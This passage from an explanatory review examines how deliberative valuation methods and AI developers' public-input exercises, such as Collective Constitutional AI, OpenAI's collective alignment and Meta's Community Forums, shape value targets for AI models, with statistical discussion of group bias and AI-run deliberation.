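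Among the 135, mean WTP for an annual pass fell from 657 to 397 yuan. The median stayed at 200 yuan, and nearly twice as many people raised their figure (49%) as lowered it (25%). The mean fell because a few people cut their offers from between 5,000 and 20,000 yuan to a few hundred. The reserve's estimated value, scaled up to all visitors, dropped from about 520 million to 314 million yuan a year. High earners had offered significantly more than others before the discussion but not afterwards. In the Icelandic groups, by contrast, income was a strong predictor of WTP.

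The researchers used the economist James Heckman's correction to find out how much of the fall was due to who had joined. One model estimates each person's chance of joining from characteristics such as age and residence. A second model takes this estimate into account when comparing WTP before and after discussion. Leaving out the correction overstated the effect of discussion by only 1.4%.

This is reassuring, but only about one kind of bias in one study. The correction assumes that marital status affects how much time people have for a discussion but doesn't otherwise affect WTP. It can't rule out every unmeasured difference, such as how much people like to argue. It also doesn't address how the original 1,264 people came to take the survey. Some belonged to paid online panels, others heard about it from five local residents, and the rest came through the researchers' contacts.

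Researchers can do better at this stage by inviting people in person. Vargas first surveyed 225 randomly selected residents, then invited 50 of them, balanced by village, education level and sex, and 39 came.

### How many opinions 95 people have

Even a perfectly representative sample loses some of its value once people start talking. Suppose a council divides 95 people into seven groups of 12 and one of 11. Their opinions are independent before the discussion, but afterwards members of the same group will tend to give similar answers because they have heard the same arguments.

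Statisticians measure the resemblance with the *intra-group correlation*, the share of all the variation in answers that lies between groups. At zero, knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their answer. At one, everybody in a group gives the same answer, and the council has only eight opinions. For a group size *m* and a correlation *ρ*, the loss of information is the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

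If the correlation after discussion is 0.3, this gives:

1 + (11 × 0.3) = 4.3

95 / 4.3 ≈ 22

The council has paid for 95 participants and learned about as much as it would from 22 people who had never met.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but data from the Colombian fishermen suggest it is not absurd. On a logarithmic scale, the real groups' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 0.4 for the artificial groups. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of about 3, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 with roughly nine people per group. This estimate is very rough, because it is based on only six groups and the difference was not statistically significant.

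A high correlation doesn't prove that anyone felt pressured. Perhaps one group included a woman whose house had flooded, and her story convinced the others that the marsh was worth restoring. That would be a good reason to change their minds. But the groups that didn't hear her story would have reached a different answer, and the same residents might have too if the council had put them in different groups.

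Suppose that an AI developer uses the 95 people to decide whether a model should point out a user's mistakes without being asked, and that 58% of the whole public would say yes after a discussion of this kind. A sample of 95 independent people would produce a majority for no about 6% of the time, and the grouped sample would do so about 22% of the time. The developer could therefore run the same process correctly twice and get opposite value targets.

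Analysts can at least avoid understating this uncertainty. When Vargas estimated the effect of the forest forum on willingness to pay, the usual correction for grouping gave a standard error of 0.30. A correction designed for small numbers of groups gave 0.44, almost 50% larger. Ignoring the grouping altogether generally understates the uncertainty even more.

### Remedies

Private final ballots are the simplest protection against open pressure. The German dissertation *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups* (Jachimowicz, 2025) provides some evidence that they matter. In its experiments, people decided how to split money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, first alone, then in groups of three after an online chat, and then alone again. Discussion made the decisions more moderate, but people returned to roughly their original choices when they were alone again.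 Without a private ballot afterwards, a joint decision would have made this temporary shift look like a real change of mind.

In New Hampshire, by contrast, people's private answers after the discussion stayed close to the panel's decision. They had spent a day learning about a complicated subject, whereas the donors had little to learn. A private ballot may therefore be a fair test of whether a discussion has had any lasting effect. It would not remove the severity shift if jurors had come to believe that higher awards were right.

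Asking people to write down their opinions first gives quieter members something to contribute before a confident speaker influences the group. The carbon dioxide groups that Dietz and colleagues studied did a version of this, and their average offer did not change. That is consistent with the idea that writing first reduces conformity, but every group did the writing, so the study can't show whether it made a difference. Written first opinions are easier to defend as a record of what people thought before discussion. Without the jurors' earlier judgements, nobody could have discovered the severity shift.

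Jachimowicz tested mixed groups, the usual remedy for polarisation, by comparing groups of donors whose first choices were similar with groups whose first choices differed. Even the like-minded groups became more moderate, so mixing was not necessary to prevent extremes in this task. Mixing did affect the outcome, and selfish participants moderated most in mixed groups. Changing the voting rule made little difference, because groups tended to agree unanimously even when the median vote would have decided the result. These were brief chats about a donation, and people with strong political loyalties may behave differently.

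A random sample can also leave out the people whom a decision affects most. Indigenous people made up only about 2.5% of Australia's population when the country held deliberative polls on reconciliation in 2001, so the organisers recruited extra Indigenous participants and placed them in half of the small groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This guaranteed that those groups would hear from them directly. Because it also over-represented Indigenous people in the sample, an analyst should reweight the final answers before treating them as an estimate of national opinion.

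Facilitators are supposed to keep leaders from dominating. At the Colombian forest forum, Vargas told the moderators not to regulate the conversation, and the leaders took more than twice their share of it. This suggests that moderators have to do more than keep people on topic, although Vargas did not compare moderation styles. Jachimowicz tried preparing participants with a short exercise in which they imagined a goal and planned how to overcome obstacles to it. This can modestly improve engagement, but it does not necessarily change the outcome.

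An active facilitator can introduce a new bias. When participants in the WeChat groups said they wanted free entry, the researchers asked whether this would help fund conservation, and fewer people supported free entry afterwards. It was a reasonable question, but nobody can tell how many would have changed their minds without it. The same concern applies to AI mediators, which can also be persuasive.

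Smaller groups would reduce the design effect. If the correlation stayed at 0.3, putting the 95 people in groups of six would lower the design effect to 2.5 and give the equivalent of 38 independent opinions. To get the equivalent of 95, a council would need about 410 people in groups of 12, or about 240 in groups of six. The second plan requires fewer participants but slightly more groups, and so more facilitators.

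However, the correlation may change with group size. One persuasive person has more influence over five listeners than over eleven, and a smaller group is less likely to include anyone who disagrees. Chen and colleagues tried to broaden their groups' discussions by passing on arguments from earlier groups. This lets a good argument reach everybody, but the groups no longer answer independently. Their averages could then be close together because they had heard the same arguments, and the usual formula would overstate how many independent opinions the researchers had collected.

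Researchers could check such assumptions if studies routinely published each group's answers separately. *Guidance for Deliberative Monetary Valuation Studies* (Schaafsma, Bartkowski and Lienhoop, 2018) proposed minimum requirements for design and reporting, and a requirement to publish answers by group would fit well among them.

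## How AI developers have collected public values

In 2023, AI companies began asking members of the public how chatbots should behave. In most of their exercises, participants could not talk to each other, which avoided group pressure but also excluded anything discussion might add. Like the valuation studies, the exercises differ in whether participants received information, discussed it and decided anything together. They also differ in whether anyone trained a model on the result.

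### Voting on rules for a chatbot

The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model first criticises and revises its own answers according to a principle. A grader model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices guide further training. Anthropic's staff had written the principles then in use, and the company wanted to see what the public would write instead.

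For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using an online platform called Polis. Participants chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" for each statement, and after 30 votes they could add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants contributed 1,127. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which seems to be the number of votes per statement.) Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not meet, such as reporting crimes to the police.

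The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools could not balance it by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused and written off-topic statements. A valuation workshop would have tried to inform these people instead of excluding them.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score that rewards agreement between opposing camps. Software sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, with about 65% of them in the larger group. The score for each statement was:

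Score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose 86% of each group agrees with one statement, while 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with another. About 86% of all participants agree with each statement, but the first scores 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74 and the second scores 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would have entered the constitution.

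That cut-off came from Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had the same number. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints these alongside the company's 58 and estimates that about half of the concepts and values overlap. The public version gave more weight to objectivity and to accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

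Merging statements affected how much each idea counted. An idea that appears in several principles has more influence on training, and the company's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. In the public version, an idea counted once even if many participants had submitted it separately. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that the team was not sure it had made the right choice.

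Participants agreed about most things. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. But the score also favoured statements that are hard to oppose, and a few of the 75 principles give almost no guidance, such as the one to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The researchers dropped one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. People would have had the most to discuss on these questions. Huang and colleagues also did not ask the public how to weigh principles that conflict, and left such trade-offs to the model.

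Anthropic calls the process online deliberation, while Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) describes it as polling. Polling is the better word because participants couldn't ask what a statement meant, answer an objection or find out what a rule would do in practice, and they never had to decide anything together. Someone who proposed that AI should not give advice, for example, didn't learn why others voted against it. Unlike in an ordinary survey, however, participants wrote most of the questions and could see each other's ideas. The exercise most resembles the first stage of the Palavas workshops, in which residents judged each benefit alone before the groups met.

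### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues then trained two small models, one on each constitution, and kept everything else the same. The two models were about equally capable. The model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the model trained on the company's constitution scored 72.4% and 85.2%.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when a question did not give enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large reduction for disability, which fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility. The constitution is the likely cause because the models were otherwise trained identically, although the researchers trained only one model on each constitution.

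Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harm, the models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, which means one would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model raters judged less harmful.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. A representative sample had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer political questions as the public would. People's beliefs are therefore a different target from how they want a model to behave, much as what a diver would donate differs from what she thinks it fair to ask of all divers.

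None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *C3AI* that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. The experiment may also have understated the effect a public constitution can have. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

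### Ranking replies alone

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of rules. By February 2025 it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a study of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible replies to each prompt by their own preference, and explained their choices.

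The researchers had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read, and compared its rankings with the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of replies, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

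The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as what participants would want when a user hinted at suicide, but the manual method would be hard to use with many more people.

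OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. They weighed the participants' preferences against questions the participants had not been asked, such as whether a permissive rule could allow mass political manipulation. A person who ranks replies to one request for a political message may well prefer the most useful one, but might object to a model that writes such messages for millions of people. In Sagoff's terms, the participants answered mainly as consumers, and OpenAI's employees made the judgement that belongs to citizens.

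The deliberation in this process took place inside OpenAI. The company acknowledges that participants judged each case without weighing trade-offs, that consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input, and that it never showed participants the final proposals. It could therefore have misread what they wanted.

### Principles from reasons and values

A ranking shows which reply someone prefers but not why, so a developer who wants general principles has to guess the reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user complains in nonsense words about a "flurk". Both replies politely ask what the user means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A developer who saw only the ranking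 could easily infer that the annotator likes detail.

Choices between replies also reveal little about problems that a model already avoids. If neither reply is cruel, choosing between them can't show that people object to cruelty. Bell and colleagues checked this by comparing two existing datasets. In HelpSteer2, annotators explain why they prefer one reply to another. In PRISM, people describe in their own words how AI should behave in general. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations. For words related to safety, the figures were 10.7% in PRISM and 2.5% in HelpSteer2.

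The Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI) method draws on both sources. A language model rewrites each explanation or statement as one or more general principles, and software groups those with similar meanings. For the general statements, the grouping is meant to keep different sets of values represented. The language model then summarises each group as a single principle.

The last step is to select the best candidates. For principles from the HelpSteer2 explanations, the score depends on how well each one predicts the annotators' choices:

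Score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

A principle relevant to 300 comparisons that predicts 240 of them correctly scores 240/309, or about 0.78, while one relevant to only three that predicts all three scores 3/12, or 0.25. Adding 9 to the denominator keeps out principles that did well by luck, but it also lowers the scores of rules for rare and serious dangers, which is another reason to include people's general statements. Since those statements come with no choices to predict, the method favours principles whose groups are tightly clustered in meaning, as a rough stand-in for consensus. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

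For comparison, the researchers built another ten-principle constitution with an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which infers principles from choices alone. They recruited 101 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and randomly assigned them to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people compared the two constitutions as wholes:

| | Favoured GCAI | Favoured ICAI | Tie |
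|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral grounding** | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| **Personal preference** | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| **Preference for governing AI in the US** | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| **Coherence** | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| **Acceptable to a diverse community** | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The preference for GCAI is large enough to be convincing even with 51 people, but it is weaker for coherence and acceptability. The paper's win rates of 74% and 71% on these measures exclude ties, and only about half of all participants rated GCAI higher on each. Participants mentioned factual accuracy most often when they explained their preferences. All 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred GCAI. In half of the 20 explanations favouring ICAI, participants said it would produce more direct answers.

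The other 50 participants each rated six principles, three from each constitution, without seeing either constitution as a whole. ICAI's principles had slightly higher average ratings on all nine questions, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bell and colleagues report a significant difference for fairness, and their confidence intervals suggest another for how well a principle resists distortion.

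Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Comparing the two lists suggests why. Nearly all of ICAI's ten principles are about giving clear, detailed and helpful answers. Few people would object to any one of them, and someone who rates them one at a time can't see that the list leaves out honesty and bias. The omission becomes obvious only when readers compare the list with one that covers those subjects.

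The Polis participants approved principles one at a time, and the researchers then combined the 75 winning principles into one document. The votes can't show whether those participants would have chosen that document over Anthropic's. Any exercise that collects votes on separate statements has this problem.

The comparison between GCAI and ICAI can't isolate the effect of the written reasons, because GCAI used both people's reasons for their choices and a second dataset of general values, while ICAI used neither. The general values may account for most of GCAI's success, since participants who cited fairness or safety all preferred GCAI, and those themes were much more common in the second dataset. Testing a constitution built from choices and reasons alone would have separated the two effects.

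The researchers also trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each constitution. The two versions scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. But when the researchers gave each version 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and read the results, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's answers and 37% of the ICAI model's.

GCAI preserves the annotators' reasons, but they never met or heard one another's, and software selected principles that none of them had seen. Bell and colleagues therefore call the results candidate constitutions and say that the people affected should discuss and ratify them before a developer trains a model on them. They leave the design of a fair ratification process to future work.

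### Exercises with discussion

Meta has gone furthest in having the public deliberate. Its *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) distinguishes the company's Community Forums from ordinary user surveys because forum participants learn about an issue before giving their views. The forums use deliberative polling, the method also used in the Texas electricity meetings. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries.

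The forum on AI chatbots took place online over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants considered 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. An advisory committee had checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discussed the proposals in small groups by video, using software that managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had stayed silent. They also put questions to panels of experts. Everyone then answered a survey individually, with no requirement to agree.

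Opinions of AI improved in all four countries:

| Share who thought AI had a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| **Germany** | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| **Spain** | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| **United States** | 49.8% | 54.4% |

In Spain and the United States, the share of participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. The views of participants who had used chatbots and those who hadn't also generally moved closer together on the proposals.

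Chatbot use, rather than discussion, may explain some of these changes. The share of participants who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys. The significance tests also treat participants as independent, even though they had talked in small groups. The rises in Brazil, Germany and the United States passed only the least demanding of the report's three thresholds, and might not have passed it if the analysis had accounted for the grouping.

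The forum did have a control group, which the Texas polls lacked. It consisted of 1,108 people who had also expressed interest in the forum and who answered both surveys without deliberating. The researchers can therefore subtract any change that would have happened anyway:

Effect = (change among participants) − (change among controls)

If support for a proposal rose by six points among participants and two among controls, the estimated effect would be four points. That estimate would combine the effects of information and discussion. It could also reflect who took part, since only 39% of those invited to the forum completed it, while 74% of the control group answered the final survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing than others to change their minds about them.

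The next forum, in October 2024, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Participants discussed how agents should offer proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

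A representative sample can leave small minorities with little influence, as the organisers of the Australian polls on reconciliation had recognised. In a 2024 study called STELA, researchers at Google DeepMind instead held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, starting from examples of language model output. They wanted to learn what each group cared about and why, not to estimate what Americans in general think. Such discussions can reveal concerns that a national vote would hide, but not how many people share them.

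In moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman published in 2024, participants reflect on their values without meeting each other. The method grew out of an OpenAI programme that funded ten outside teams to test ways of collecting democratic input. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what should matter when an AI gives advice in three contentious situations, one of them about abortion. Participants then compared values that different people had expressed and judged whether moving from one to another would make someone wiser. These judgements form the links of the graph, and the values with many links leading to them become the target. About 89% of participants thought the result was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

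This method is closer than Polis to how Kenter and colleagues think people form values, because it connects general principles with a particular case. But participants discussed their reasons with a machine, not with each other, and the "wisest" value still depends on combining individual votes.

### From public input to deployed models

The clearest effect on a deployed model is a one-sentence principle in the constitution for Claude 3, a model family released in March 2024. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* reports that the company added this principle from the public exercise. It says that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic credits it with reducing stereotype bias. Anthropic had already published most of the other principles in May 2023.

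Anthropic has since replaced that constitution. The 2023 version was a list of principles, while the January 2026 version is a detailed document meant to help the model exercise judgement in new situations (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic credits its own staff and several Claude models as authors. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* adds that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped. The acknowledgements list colleagues and external reviewers but mention no public vote. The new format probably makes public input harder to use, because a popular statement can be added directly to a list but has to fit the reasoning of a long explanatory text.

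Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a study of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted more time for life outside work. This later study had about 80 times as many participants as the Polis exercise, but they were customers rather than a sample of the public, and they described their hopes for AI instead of choosing rules for it.

OpenAI's exercise could influence training more directly, because the Model Spec is partly a training target. The company adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest, and said the adopted changes would appear in the next release. It did not report training one model on the old text and another on the new, so the exercise does not show how much the public's input changed a model's behaviour. OpenAI has since said it is investing in similar ways of collecting public feedback.

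Meta's results are even harder to trace. Survey findings from its forums inform its product and policy decisions alongside expert advice. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to bringing such input into its systems was "very real", but this statement of intent is not evidence that a model changed.

In all these cases the company decided what to ask and how to use the answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a few people still make most of the important choices in AI development. They propose using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, to let others take part in those choices.

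### Polled and deliberated targets

The exercises combine the ingredients of deliberation in different ways:

| Exercise | Information | Discussion among participants | Joint decision | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Example statements | No | No | Trained a small model; one principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Sample replies | No | No | Changes to the Model Spec |
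| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | Briefings and experts | Yes | No | Advice to the company |
| STELA, 2024 | Examples of model output | Yes, within each group | Not the aim | Research on norms |
| Moral graph elicitation, 2024 | Other people's values | No, a chatbot interviewed them | No | A proposed training target |
| GCAI, 2026 | Sample replies for some | No | No | Trained a small model |

None of these exercises used both polling and deliberation to collect value targets from the same population, then trained a model on each target. None of the exercises that included discussion went on to train a model. Huang and colleagues trained two models, but compared a public constitution with a company's. Bell and colleagues compared two ways of processing written data.

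Meta's forum came closest to supplying the data needed to compare a model trained on people's initial views with one trained on their views after deliberation. It surveyed the same participants before and after they deliberated, on proposals specific enough to become instructions for a chatbot. A developer could train one model on each set of answers. The two models would receive different instructions only where deliberation had moved support for a proposal across the developer's chosen threshold. If 60% of participants wanted a rule before the weekend of deliberation and 70% wanted it afterwards, a developer who follows the majority would train both models on the same rule.

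## Deliberation run or simulated by AI systems

Most valuation studies involved fewer than 100 people, because deliberation takes hours of each participant's time and requires a facilitator. AI could do the facilitator's work, or take part in the discussion so that people don't have to.

### Moving the meeting online

Some of the savings don't require AI. *Integrating online deliberation into ecosystem service valuation* (Chen, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) discusses holding valuation groups by text chat, voice call or video. Nobody has to travel, and anonymous participants may pay more attention to what is said than to who says it. But online groups exclude people without internet access, people who are good with computers can dominate, and anonymous participants are more likely to be abusive.

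Online meetings don't solve the problem of recruitment. Only 16% of the survey respondents joined the WeChat discussion of the Fanjing reserve. Chen and colleagues put the figure at 96 out of 1,683 (6%) for the British marine workshops, which met in person. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the higher rate to the online format. But about five in six of the Chinese respondents didn't join a discussion they could have joined from a phone, so travel can't have been the main obstacle.

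*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A developer who used an AI facilitator to ask how a model should behave could lose many of the people with the strongest objections.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to help small groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. A typical group had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

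1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winners of this simulated election.
3. The participants rank the statements they are shown, and the same rule picks a winner.
4. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
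5. The machine drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
6. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

In 75 of the groups, one member competed with the machine as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they had no critiques to work from. The comparison also tested only statement writing, so it does not show that the machine would outperform a skilled facilitator.

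Participants also came to agree more with one another. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups.

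Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statements. Their agreement did not rise, so seeing others' opinions was not enough to produce convergence. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement had won. This suggests that the effect comes from a mediator consulting everyone privately and proposing a compromise, whether or not the mediator is an AI.

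The participants never talk to each other, which protects them from open group pressure but also prevents them from questioning the person who holds the opposing view. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and leaves people only to produce and rate opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation.

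The evidence partly answers the worry about agreement, which resembles Ward's warning about juries. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that a statement can record a group's disagreements. The complaint about privacy is harder to answer because it concerns a deliberate feature of the design.

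No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest test is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), in which groups divided money between charities, some with a language model facilitating their conversation. Participants liked having the facilitator, but it did not significantly increase consensus. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because groups without a facilitator already agreed so strongly that there was little room for improvement, and because this facilitator joined a live chat instead of collecting opinions privately.

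Nobody has yet shown that the Habermas Machine can work at scale, either. The experiments used groups of up to five, a size that human mediators can handle. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process among clusters of ten tables and finally among the clusters. People could check the statements at every level. However, the researchers warn that seeking broad approval in a very large group could produce short, bland statements.

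### Generative social choice

A single statement may be the wrong goal when people hold several distinct views. *Generative social choice*, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses a language model to produce a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

Suppose 100 residents write down what they think about a marsh, and the council wants five statements. Each statement should represent about 20 people. The procedure has the model draft a statement that about 20 residents would strongly support, sets those residents aside, and repeats with the remaining 80. If 60 residents care about floods, 20 care about birds and 20 object to pricing nature, the council should get three statements about floods, one about birds and one objection. A consensus statement might well have left out the objection.

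This is aggregation, because the residents never respond to each other. The model uses what they have written to estimate how they would rate statements they haven't seen. If a farmer would have changed his mind after hearing about a neighbour's flooded house, the five statements still represent his old opinion. The Habermas Machine makes similar predictions in its simulated election, but then lets people criticise the result.

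### Agents that speak for people

Other researchers want to save participants' time by having AI agents deliberate for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* with 746 Americans, who had to divide an AI safety budget between four priorities. Each participant tried three methods on different topics. In one, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

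On average, participants rated direct participation 7.6 out of 10, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. By these ratings, the agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation. The paper's headline figure, that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap, comes from a separate questionnaire.

People also changed their own preferred budgets more when they took part directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, against 13.9 when an agent represented them. Some of this change is probably ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget exactly the same way twice. The small difference suggests that people learn a little less from a discussion they didn't join.

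The study did not compare the agents' budgets with those of a human group. Even in the "direct" discussions, each participant talked to four AI agents playing invented people. Participants thought their agents represented them accurately, but an agent can report someone's opinion accurately even if it cannot predict how a conversation would have changed that opinion.

Unequal voice can also be a problem when agents deliberate. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the final budget when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. Whereas community leaders dominated the discussion at the Colombian forest forum, a forum of agents could favor whoever writes the most forceful instructions or has access to the best model.

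*Habermolt* is a public website where agents take part in discussions while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and uses them to write opinions and rank possible group statements. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that opinions the agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents' opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

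Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through the site's own agents ever revised one. Low and colleagues did not compare the results with a discussion among the users themselves, and they acknowledge that the platform can't yet show whether deliberating through an agent changes people's preferences.

They also found signs of the blandness that Tessler and colleagues had feared. Of ten ways to produce a group statement, the site's own method gave the most representative statements, but two AI judges rated them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements represented the agents less well. A few very vague principles had likewise entered Anthropic's public constitution because they won broad approval.

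*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents stakeholders for a policy problem, gives each one a value system and has them debate. The stakeholders don't represent particular people, and the system reports unresolved disagreements instead of forcing a consensus. The researchers tried rerunning past policy debates using only web pages from before each debate ended, but they don't report how often the system reproduced the outcome. Even if it did so often, that would show only that it could predict policy decisions, which may differ from what the public would conclude after a discussion. The researchers say the system's results are no substitute for consulting the population.

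### Simulated citizens and a real panel

In 2017, a panel of South Koreans deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues simulated this deliberation in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). They created 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one person who had answered the first survey. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. They repeated the simulation with six language models, and also had the agents go through the same rounds without seeing each other's messages.

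| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Agents, range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| **Before information** | 57% | 29–89% |
| **After information** | 59% | 34–63% |
| **After discussion** | 59% | 31–49% |
| **After the same rounds alone** | – | 28–49% |

The real panel's overall opinion barely moved during its three-day session, while the agents' support shifted by up to 18 percentage points. With every model, the agents ended with a majority against the reactors, the opposite of the panel's conclusion. Their final positions were similar whether or not they could see each other's messages, so most of the shift didn't depend on discussion. The agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source.

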